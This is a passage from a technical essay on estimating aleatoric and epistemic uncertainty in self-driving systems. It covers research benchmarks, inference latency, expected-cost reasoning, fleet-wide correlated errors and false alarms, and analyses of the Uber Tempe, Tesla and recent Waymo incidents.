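The Mahalanobis method came first, but it was the only one trained to detect these corruptions at this severity. At severity level three, its lead had already disappeared. DDU, which also measures distance in feature space, came last with an AUC of 0.675, where guessing would score 0.5. This suggests that the Mahalanobis method won because of its special training more than because it measures distance. That is discouraging for self-driving cars, because their engineers don't have examples of the inputs they most need to detect.

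Among the methods that produce a distribution of predictions, the shallow ensemble did best. It is also one of the cheapest, so saving computation does not necessarily make detection worse. But its success depended on the formula. With the standard split into average entropy and mutual information, it did no better than an ordinary network. (The two parts of that split were also highly correlated, for every method tested.)

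The uncertainty added in this test is partly aleatoric, because corruptions such as blur, noise and fog remove information from the picture. The corrupted photographs also show the same 1,000 classes as the ordinary ones. A method that does well on them could therefore still give a confident answer about an animal that was not in its training data, while a method with a poor score might correctly flag the animal as unfamiliar.

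A detector of unfamiliar inputs may also be useless for other purposes. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary photographs. Two evidential methods were considerably better at this than the rest, but they were less accurate classifiers. They lost their advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues discarded each method's most uncertain predictions and measured the accuracy of the remainder. A vehicle might therefore need one estimate for strange inputs and another for ordinary mistakes, and would have to compute both fast enough.

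### Recent driving systems

Sampling can be fast enough for driving if the car repeats only a small part of the work. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents EnDfuser, which plans 128 possible paths for every camera and lidar frame. EnDfuser is a single network, despite the word "ensemble" in the title. Its perception part runs once per frame, and its planner then uses diffusion to turn 128 random paths into plausible ones in two steps.

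On an NVIDIA RTX 4090, this takes about 34 milliseconds per frame, or 29 frames a second. TransFuser++, the system it builds on, plans one path in 30 milliseconds. Producing 128 paths takes no longer than producing one, because the graphics card computes them in parallel. The number of steps affects speed more, because the steps must run one after another. With 16 steps instead of two, the rate falls to 15 frames a second.

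Wintel and colleagues measured uncertainty by the variance of the speeds in the 128 paths. They looked at the 100 most uncertain moments in a set of simulated drives. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction, and seven involved a collision. In the other 17, they found no clear cause.

The measured uncertainty also did not rise before one collision, in which the car changed lanes during a right turn, did not react to a vehicle on its right and hit it. Wintel and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few such situations or too one-sided a selection of them.

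All 128 paths come from the same weights, so if the network never learned to give way in that situation, every path can contain the same mistake. The paths vary mainly because the network has learned that several speeds are plausible, for example when another driver might or might not yield. Wintel and colleagues note that some of this uncertainty is aleatoric and acknowledge that variance alone cannot separate it from epistemic uncertainty. Drawing 1,000 paths would measure the same variation more precisely, but engineers would still need another set of weights to find out what an equally good network would have done.

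An ensemble need not be slow either. Running five complete, separately trained copies of EnDfuser one after another on the same card would take about 170 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second covers 5.1 metres. Five planners sharing one perception network should take much less time, but they would all miss whatever that network misses. Wintel and colleagues tested neither arrangement.

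In 2026, Tao and colleagues still rejected epistemic methods, including evidential learning, as too slow for driving. Their objection is less convincing for evidential learning than for sampling, because an evidential network needs only one run. The stair-climbing robot uses one on a much smaller computer than theirs. There are good reasons to distrust evidential estimates, but they don't concern speed. Tao and colleagues also mention single-pass methods such as DDU as a way to reduce computation further.

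Tao and colleagues' own system takes 34 milliseconds per frame on an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, and estimates only aleatoric uncertainty. It responded strongly to most of the simulated faults. When the lidar signal failed completely, for example, the average noise estimate rose to 58 times the normal level. But a shift in the camera's colours raised the estimate by only about 10 percent. The team thinks the network's features are relatively insensitive to this change, and doesn't yet know whether it affects the driving. Any method that works from one network's features could have the same problem, because if a change in the input leaves the features almost the same, a distance or an evidence count calculated from them will hardly change.

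| System | What it estimates | Hardware | Time per prediction | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Gal | Learned noise | Titan X | 150 ms | 4.5 m |
| Kendall and Gal | 50 dropout samples | Titan X | about 7,500 ms | 225 m |
| Dong and colleagues | Evidential distribution | Onboard computer, 16 GB | under 100 ms | under 3 m |
| Wintel and colleagues | Spread of 128 paths | RTX 4090 | 34 ms | 1.0 m |
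| Tao and colleagues | Learned noise | RTX 6000 Ada | 34 ms | 1.0 m |

The rows differ in task, sensors and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the methods by speed. The distances for the newer systems are also hypothetical. The stair-climbing robot moved at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and EnDfuser averaged about 8 km/h on one simulated benchmark and 5 km/h on another. No system in the table has been shown to detect unfamiliar situations reliably at motorway speed.

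### Driving models that reason in language

Some researchers now use far more computing time for a single driving decision. *Factor Drive* (Huang, She and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving system based on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that takes in images and text. The system receives four images from the front camera and writes out its reasoning in two to five steps before it gives a path for the next four seconds. For example, it might describe the bend ahead, then a car about to merge, and then how much to slow down.

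A language model normally writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another run of the network. A paragraph of 100 tokens therefore takes about 100 runs in sequence. Later runs need less computation than the first because the model can reuse stored results, but each run still can't start until the previous one finishes.

Suppose the reasoning and the path together take 3.4 seconds to generate. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 102 metres in that time. The path covers only four seconds, so most of it would be out of date before the car could begin to follow it.

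This is a research system, and its benchmarks use recorded drives in which traffic does not advance while the model generates its reasoning. The system scored 91.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark, ahead of the previous best of 90.6. On nuScenes, adding the reasoning steps reduced the average collision rate from 0.12 to 0.10 percent but increased the average position error from 0.28 to 0.29 metres.

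Such a system is too slow in this form for a car that has to react within a tenth of a second, so it doesn't prove that vehicles have computing time to spare. But it shows that researchers will use extra computing time for a modest gain in safety, and estimating epistemic uncertainty deserves extra time too. In the 3.4 seconds assumed above, an RTX 4090 could run all of EnDfuser about 100 times, enough for an ensemble of 20 separately trained copies to process five frames each.

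## Which uncertainty does a safe decision depend on?

Estimating epistemic uncertainty is worth the extra computing time only if the estimate can change what the car does. The usual argument is that it can, because it should warn of inputs unlike the training data. Varshney made part of this argument before the 2017 rule.

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) describes several neural networks that learned from rewards and penalties to choose a car's actions at simulated intersections. When the networks disagreed too much about an action, the car took a safe one instead. This removed all collisions in situations like those in training and most collisions in unfamiliar ones.

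*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) reports a similar test with a 12-metre truck. In training, the crossing cars drove at no more than 15 metres per second. As the researchers raised the maximum to 25, collisions became much more common. Limiting the disagreement among the networks reduced collisions to almost zero, but the truck then failed more often to cross within the 100 seconds allowed.

### Hazards that more training data would not remove

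Many dangers on the road involve mostly aleatoric uncertainty. Low sun can wash out a camera image, a parked van can hide a child, and an approaching driver may or may not turn.

The simulated truck also had to cross an intersection where obstacles hid some of the traffic. When the researchers trained it to maximise its average reward, it drove through at full speed unless it detected a crossing car, and it collided in 10.8 percent of the test runs. When they trained it on the worse half of the possible outcomes, it slowed down near the hidden area and collided in only 0.1 percent, but its average crossing took 24.0 seconds instead of 15.8. In one run where only the faster truck crashed, both versions had estimated a small probability of a collision, but the slower one gave it more weight.

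Losing track of a hidden road user can be as dangerous as never detecting one. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a case in which another vehicle hides a moving road user. An existing system, SparseDrive, drops the road user from its scene and plans a path that crosses the one the road user then takes. BeyondSight keeps an estimate of the hidden road user's position and leaves more room. This is one selected example, but the problem in it is clearly not a lack of familiarity with road users.

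Modelling only aleatoric uncertainty can also improve planning. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, built a camera-only system that maps the road from above and estimates the probability p that each point is drivable. The planner does not use p directly, but this score:

score = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

Here H is the entropy of p in bits. The formula lowers a probability of 0.9 to a score of 0.71, so the planner relies less on doubtful ground. It rates each path by the lowest score along it. On difficult and safety-critical scenes, this raised the overall driving score from 66.55 to 69.19, compared with 89.74 for human drivers. The formula also raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.29, which is odd for a safety score, but a separate rule discards paths that cross non-drivable points. Ryu and colleagues leave uncertainty in the model itself to future work.

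In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car with advice from a rule-based expert, which it requested when either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty was unusually high. After training, they tested a simpler safeguard that stopped the car when aleatoric uncertainty was high. In fairly dense traffic, the best version succeeded in 76 percent of runs, compared with 73.5 percent without the safeguard. That gain is smaller than the variation between runs, and they report no matching test of an epistemic safeguard, so the result does not show which kind of uncertainty is the better signal for stopping the car.

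### When the source makes no difference

Suppose a car's software gives a probability of 0.1 that a shape ahead is a pedestrian. Hitting a pedestrian costs 100 and stopping needlessly costs 20, in arbitrary units chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Stopping for a real pedestrian costs nothing. The expected costs are:

driving on: 0.1 × 100 = 10

stopping: 0.9 × 20 = 18

With these losses, the car should drive on. The calculation uses only the total probability, so it makes no difference whether the 0.1 comes from fog or from an unfamiliar kind of object. For any probability p, driving on has the lower expected loss when 100p is less than 20(1 − p), that is, when p is below one sixth.

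Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the source of a system's uncertainty may be irrelevant if the system has to decide immediately. Bayesians often use this argument to defend working with ordinary probabilities alone.

But the argument holds only if 0.1 is the right probability. Engineers can check this for familiar inputs by counting how often a pedestrian was really there, but they have no such record for unfamiliar ones. If 30 percent of the strange shapes that get a probability of 0.1 are pedestrians, driving on has an expected loss of 30, while stopping has an expected loss of only 14. An ideal Bayesian model with the right assumptions would already account for epistemic uncertainty in the probability. Practical networks only approximate such a model, so high epistemic uncertainty is also a reason to distrust the total uncertainty.

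### What it is worth to find out

The source of the uncertainty matters more when the car has other options. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a system can often refuse or delay a decision, or act to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose ten equally credible models assess the shape, and their estimates still average 0.1. The car would drive on at an expected loss of 10, but it might be able to find out which model is right first.

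| Probabilities from the ten models | Expected cost now | Expected cost after learning which is right | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Five 0.05, five 0.15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Five 0, five 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Nine 0, one 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If all ten models give 0.1, finding out which one is right adds no information. If nine give 0 and one gives 1, finding out settles whether there is a pedestrian and saves the whole 10. In the second row, the models disagree, but 0.05 and 0.15 are both below one sixth, so the car would keep driving whichever model was right.

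Models can disagree more without making it more useful to learn which are right. If five models give 0.3 and five give 0.9, their mutual information is about 0.30 bits, compared with 0.11 bits for the group split between 0 and 0.2. But the car should stop at either 0.3 or 0.9, so learning which is right would not change its decision. Some researchers therefore define epistemic uncertainty by the loss it causes.

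A second sensor can help even when all ten models agree. Suppose the car has a radar that detects 90 percent of pedestrians and gives a false detection in 10 percent of cases where there is no pedestrian, and that its errors are independent of the camera's. If the car stops whenever the radar detects something, it stops needlessly 9 percent of the time, which contributes 1.8 to the expected loss, and misses a pedestrian 1 percent of the time, which contributes 1. The expected loss falls from 10 to 2.8. Heiss and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of measurements, and measuring something new can reduce it.

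The source of the uncertainty therefore helps determine which remedy will work. A remote operator might recognise a kangaroo that the software has never learned to identify, but fog in the camera image obscures the operator's view too. Creeping forward can reveal what is behind a van, but it doesn't teach the network to recognise an unfamiliar animal. Labelled pictures of that animal can help every car in the fleet recognise it.

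*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines the value of a prediction as how much it lowers the expected loss when a system uses it to choose an action. If the probabilities are correct, this value is never negative, because the system could always choose as it would have without the prediction. But the definition leaves out the time needed to obtain the prediction, and a moving car may become unable to stop in time while it waits.

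Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, include both the benefit and the delay. Their simulated car can send a question to a larger vision-language model in a data centre. The system first plans a path for a cautious version of the scene, in which it enlarges uncertain obstacles. It then samples other plausible positions for those obstacles, plans again for each and calculates:

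expected planning gain = average of (cautious cost − new cost) / cautious cost

The car asks for help only if the gain outweighs the burden of the request and the reply is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. On a 110-metre route with four unknown objects, it made two requests and finished in 22.4 seconds on average, while a car that asked every five seconds made four requests and took 24.1 seconds. In more varied tests, the selective car succeeded in nearly all runs. With two unknown objects, its success rate was over 6 percent higher than that of the next best method. With only one unknown object, asking at fixed intervals was slightly faster.

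The calculation starts from the cautious scene, so the gain mainly measures how much needless caution an answer would remove. It covers only obstacles the car has detected, so it leaves out the benefit of discovering one it missed. Chen and colleagues also assume that the larger model's answer is more accurate. This is reasonable for an object that only the larger model was trained on, such as a vending machine, but less so for an object that neither model was trained on.

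### The same error in every car

The expected-cost calculation concerns one car at one moment, but a company may run the same software in thousands of cars. If its fleet encounters a certain kind of object 1,000 times, and the probability of failure is 0.001 each time, the expected number of failures is one.

If the errors are independent, perhaps because of random sensor noise, the fleet has a 37 percent chance of no failures and about one chance in nine million of ten or more. The standard deviation of the number of failures is about 1. Suppose instead that 0.001 is the probability that the software has a flaw that makes it fail every time. The fleet then has a 99.9 percent chance of no failures and a 0.1 percent chance of 1,000. The expected number is still one, but the standard deviation is about 32.

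Both cases follow from one formula. If every encounter has the same unknown probability of failure p, then for N encounters:

variance of the number of failures = N × average of p(1 − p) + N² × variance of p

The part with N is aleatoric, and the part with N² is epistemic. Even a small epistemic share for one car can therefore become the main risk for the fleet:

| Epistemic share of the variance in one encounter | Aleatoric part over 1,000 encounters | Epistemic part over 1,000 encounters | Standard deviation |
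|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 999 | 31.6 |

In the middle row, epistemic uncertainty is 1 percent of the variance for a single encounter but 91 percent for the fleet. An engineer following the rule for large datasets might reasonably ignore it in one car, but the company's safety team could not. The formula assumes that the company keeps using the same software. In practice, the company could stop the fleet after the first few failures, so the ability to react quickly matters more when cars share errors.

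Machine-learning researchers study this problem as the difference between marginal predictions, which concern one outcome at a time, and joint predictions, which concern several outcomes together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two beliefs about a coin. One is that each toss independently has a two-thirds chance of heads. The other is that the coin always lands the same way, with a two-thirds chance that this is heads. Both give a one-third chance of tails on the next toss, but the chance of ten tails in a row is about 1 in 59,000 under the first belief and one third under the second.

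Wen and colleagues also show why this matters for decisions. Suppose a film service recommends two films to a customer whose taste it does not know, hoping the customer will like at least one. If it picks two films with broad appeal, the customer has a 62 percent chance of liking each, but a more than 10 percent chance of liking neither. Two other films have only a 50 percent chance each, but every customer likes exactly one of them, so recommending both is almost certain to work. Similarly, when a car uses one detector as a backup for another, two excellent detectors that fail on the same objects may protect it less than two weaker ones that fail on different objects.

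If a network gives only a separate probability for each case, engineers can multiply those probabilities to get a joint prediction, but only by treating the outcomes as independent. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) explains that such a prediction is the same whether the uncertainty comes from ambiguity or from a lack of data.

The common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty do not necessarily solve this problem. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared them on artificial classification problems with known correct probabilities. It measured the error in the predicted probabilities for one case at a time and for ten cases together.

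| Method | Error, one case | Error, ten cases together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |

The methods performed almost equally well on single predictions. On joint predictions, dropout and ordinary ensembles did little better than one network, while the ensemble with prior functions did much better. A prior function is a random function that is added to each network and stays fixed during training, so the networks' predictions still differ where there is little data. Hoel and colleagues used this kind of ensemble at their intersections.

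Osband and colleagues also tested the methods on a task that required repeated decisions. The methods' success correlated strongly with the quality of their joint predictions, but not significantly with the quality of their single predictions. The problems were tiny, with two input numbers each, so the ranking may not hold for driving networks. But the results show that testing one prediction at a time can miss differences in joint predictions that matter to a fleet.

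### A racing car that slows down when it is unsure

In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues tested a simple response to uncertainty on a real car. The car competes in Formula Student, a university engineering competition, on tracks marked with coloured cones. A classifier uses the camera image to predict whether the track ahead is straight or bends left or right, with three degrees of sharpness for each direction.

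The classifier is a random-set neural network, which can assign belief to a set of answers, such as "an easy or medium left turn", without dividing that belief among the individual answers. Of its 1,187 labelled images, the team used 919 ordinary ones for training and testing, and kept the other 268, which show fallen cones, randomly placed cones and confusing turns, solely to test the uncertainty estimates.

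| Classifier | Accuracy, seven classes | Accuracy, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random-set network | 75.5% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary network | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Bayesian network | 56.5% | 82.6% |

The three-class test asked only for straight, left or right. The random-set network also separated ordinary images from the confusing ones most clearly, so the team installed it in the car. A controller then adjusted the requested speed according to the entropy of each prediction:

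| Entropy | Speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Throttle off |

With seven classes, the highest possible entropy is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. An even split among four classes has an entropy of 2 bits, at which the car would still drive at full speed. The throttle cuts out only when the prediction is about as uncertain as an even split among six. This policy avoids slowing the car when the prediction is split only between an easy and a medium bend, but it also lets the car keep driving when the prediction is quite uncertain.

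On an ordinary lap, the car kept close to the requested speed for the first 35 seconds, then slowed briefly at complex turns and nearly stopped in some tight or ambiguous sections. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed for much longer and often nearly stopped. The results cover only speed, so they show that the car became more cautious but not how many mistakes this prevented.

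The controller acts on total uncertainty rather than epistemic uncertainty alone. This makes sense for a car that can only respond by slowing down, which is useful both when the view is unclear and when the layout is new. It also avoids a problem described in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), which is that different models define epistemic uncertainty differently. But the team could not determine from total entropy alone whether to collect more pictures of a certain layout or fit a better camera.

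### False alarms

A car that stopped at every doubt would be useless, and stopping can itself be dangerous. In the truck simulation, the fallback was to stop only if the truck could do so before the intersection, because stopping in the middle could cause more collisions. The researchers also measured how caution affected the truck in dense traffic. They set a limit on the spread of the estimated outcomes, above which the truck used its fallback:

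| Limit on the spread | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| 4 | 0.9% | 33.5 s |
| 3 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |

Over 1,000 crossings, a limit of 3 prevents about 12 collisions and adds 1,700 seconds, a little over two minutes per collision avoided. Tightening the limit from 2 to 1 prevents about two more collisions and adds 22,000 seconds, about three hours for each. The simulated cars ignored the truck, so collisions were more common than they would be in real traffic, but each gain in safety would probably still take more time than the last.

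Driving slowly is worth the delay only if the penalty for a collision is large enough. The truck earned 10 points for crossing and lost 10 for colliding, and each second of delay reduced the value of a later reward by 5 percent. On a rough calculation that ignores penalties for near misses, driving fast through the partly hidden intersection was worth about 3.5 points and driving slowly about 2.9. Driving fast was therefore sensible under these rewards, even though the truck that did so collided in 10.8 percent of runs. A collision penalty above about 22 points would have made driving slowly the better choice, even with the same uncertainty estimates.

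When hazards are rare, most warnings can be false alarms. Chen and colleagues treat an object as possibly unknown if the detector's confidence is below 0.8. In their test, this flagged 61 percent of the unknown objects and 11 percent of the known ones. If only one object in 1,000 on a real road were unknown, 100,000 objects would produce about 11,050 warnings, of which only 61 would concern unknown objects. The other 39 unknown objects would cause no warning. Stopping for every warning would be intolerable, and raising the confidence threshold to catch more unknown objects would produce even more false alarms.

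A monitor can reduce false alarms by ignoring prediction errors that would not affect the car's path. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) built a monitor that calculates how an error in predicting another vehicle's movement changes the quality of the car's own plan, and raises an alarm only if the error is harmful. It comes with measures of how often it misses a harmful error or gives a false alarm.

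Better uncertainty estimates also help. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that ensembles of even relatively few networks detected most dangerous behaviour in simulated driving with no false alarms. Having no false alarms in a simulator doesn't guarantee a low rate on the road. Even a rate of one in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms in a fleet that processes a billion images.

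### Should uncertainty about the domain count separately?

In 2026, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in *Position*, argued that safety-critical systems should count three sources of uncertainty: aleatoric, epistemic and domain uncertainty. Domain uncertainty is doubt about whether the input belongs to the kind of data for which the model was built. They argue that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate, and that methods based on the split are therefore not the best way to deal with either familiar or unfamiliar inputs. Their alternative is to model the input x and the answer y together, given the training data D:

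p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D)

An ordinary classifier estimates only the last factor, such as the probability of a pedestrian given the image. The other factor, p(x | D), measures how likely such an image is. A classifier might assign a pedestrian probability of 0.1 to two images, but if one resembles thousands of training images and the other resembles none, the 0.1 is less trustworthy for the unfamiliar image.

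Under the usual definitions, this third source is not strictly necessary, because an out-of-distribution input should already have high epistemic uncertainty. In practice, though, networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer about a strange object, and a separate measure of familiarity might still detect that the object is strange. Methods that measure distance from the training data already work this way.

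A car would need to keep the two factors separate, because their product alone may not show which one is low. A familiar image with an unlikely answer can have the same joint probability as a strange image with a likely one. Unfamiliarity also doesn't measure danger. An unusual roadside advertisement may make an image very improbable without affecting the car's path, while a street with a child hidden behind a parked van may look ordinary.

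## What do failures of real self-driving cars show?

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation and noted Waymo's report that the injuries were minor. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, Waymo also said the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, which would have removed about seven eighths of its kinetic energy.

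The uncertainty before the child appeared was aleatoric, because no sensor on the car could detect a child through an SUV. It would have been useful to estimate the probability that someone was about to step out, given that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported how hard the car braked, but not whether it had already slowed because of that risk.

### The Tesla crash of 2016

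The fatal crash that Kendall and Gal describe at the start of their 2017 paper happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning left across the road. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky.

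The federal investigations of the crash point to a more basic problem than a poor estimate of uncertainty. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found in 2017 that Tesla's software was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and did not identify this one. The car gave no warning and did not brake. NHTSA found no defect, and explained that automatic emergency braking systems of that period were designed to prevent rear-end collisions. High uncertainty about the trailer could have helped only if engineers had also programmed the car to respond to that uncertainty.

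The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla's driver for relying too much on the automation. It also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to their operating domain, the conditions they are designed for.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lights. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

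| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
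| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and either treated her as stationary or assumed she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It always treated unknown objects as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

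The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, but the software gave the planner a single path each time. Suppose instead that it had kept three possibilities open and estimated how likely each kind of object was to cross in front of the car:

| Object | Probability | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.4 | 5% |
| Bicycle | 0.3 | 20% |
| Unknown object | 0.3 | 40% |

The total chance of crossing is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 20 percent. A planner that received only the most likely label, "vehicle", would use 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why McAllister and colleagues wanted each part of the software to pass its uncertainty on to the next. An even simpler fix would have been to keep the record of her movement regardless of the label, and Uber made that change after the crash.

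When the software detected an emergency, it also held back the brakes for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

A rough calculation suggests that the earlier prediction errors mattered more than the delay. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 20 metres per second. The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could increase. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, or 62 metres with the one-second delay. If the software had predicted the crossing by then, the car could have stopped in time even with the delay.

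The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. When the delay ended, the car sounded an alert and started to slow gradually. Uber had designed the software not to brake as hard as possible when doing so could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, a rule it also changed afterwards. Without the delay, but with the same limits on braking, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39.

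The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone as the probable cause, not the software. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which might have been a backup that did not depend on Uber's classifications.

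### A police officer hidden by traffic

A Waymo car lost information in a similar way in May 2026, at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the car recognised the officer's signal and stopped, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the way ahead cleared, the car set off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

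The car had interpreted the officer's signal correctly, so a better estimate of uncertainty about the gesture would not have prevented the collision. The car needed to keep treating the order as valid while the officer was out of view. Waymo's software lost information when traffic blocked the view, much as Uber's did when a label changed. BeyondSight, the research system that keeps an estimate of a hidden road user's position, addresses a related problem.

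Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. (A recall of self-driving software often means an update or a restriction on where the cars may drive, without anyone taking them to a garage.)

### When hundreds of cars ask for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to continue. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals that day. But there were so many requests that some cars had to wait for an answer and added to the congestion.

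Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times during San Francisco's December power outage, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. A Waymo spokesperson said just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, which makes an average of about two stoppages per car. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo cars also blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage.

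In this case the software did register uncertainty, and it chose a response that works well for one car. The response failed because so many cars used it at once. Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants. Suppose that all 70 are on duty, each request takes one minute to answer, and 800 cars each reach a dark intersection after four minutes of driving:

| Share of intersections where cars ask | Cars waiting at any time | Time per request |
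|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47 | 1 minute |
| 50% | 240 | 3.4 minutes |

If cars ask at twice as many intersections, five times as many cars end up waiting, because the staff can no longer keep up. The real figures are not public, but the calculation shows why a modest increase in caution can suddenly overwhelm a fleet. A car that estimates the value of asking, as Chen and colleagues' simulated car does, would also have to account for how many other cars are asking.

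According to a legal commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so clearing the streets could require moving certain cars first. That is hard to arrange if the software and its remote staff treat each car separately.

Waymo's main technical response was to send its cars more information about power outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This is a sensible way to reduce epistemic uncertainty, because one message can resolve the same uncertainty for every car. But outage information isn't enough to predict whether a particular driver will yield at a four-way stop. If the cars request confirmation less often, they must assess that risk on their own more often.

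### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

The software had therefore registered the hazard, but slowing down was a poor compromise. It makes sense for a shallow puddle, but deep water can make a car lose control even at reduced speed. Suppose that entering deep water slowly costs 80, driving slowly through shallow water costs 2, stopping needlessly costs 10 and stopping for deep water costs nothing. For a probability p that the water is deep, the expected costs are:

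slowing and driving in: 80p + 2(1 − p)

stopping: 10(1 − p)

Stopping is better whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If Waymo's software estimated p at 30 percent, the estimate was good enough and the rule for using it was wrong. If it estimated p at 2 percent, driving in slowly was reasonable given that estimate, but the estimate was too low. The word "potentially" fits both cases, so we can't tell whether a better uncertainty estimate would have kept the car out of the water.

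On the day of the incident, before it knew how to judge the water better, Waymo began to restrict its cars at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and map changes. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall report in May. The first restrictions had evidently not solved the whole problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets.

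### Closed freeway lanes

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo said that in the Bay Area incidents its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better uncertainty estimates could help with the first problem by showing that the software was unsure whether the lane was open. They would help less with the second, because a car that correctly recognises a closed lane may still enter it if the planner treats another hazard as more serious.

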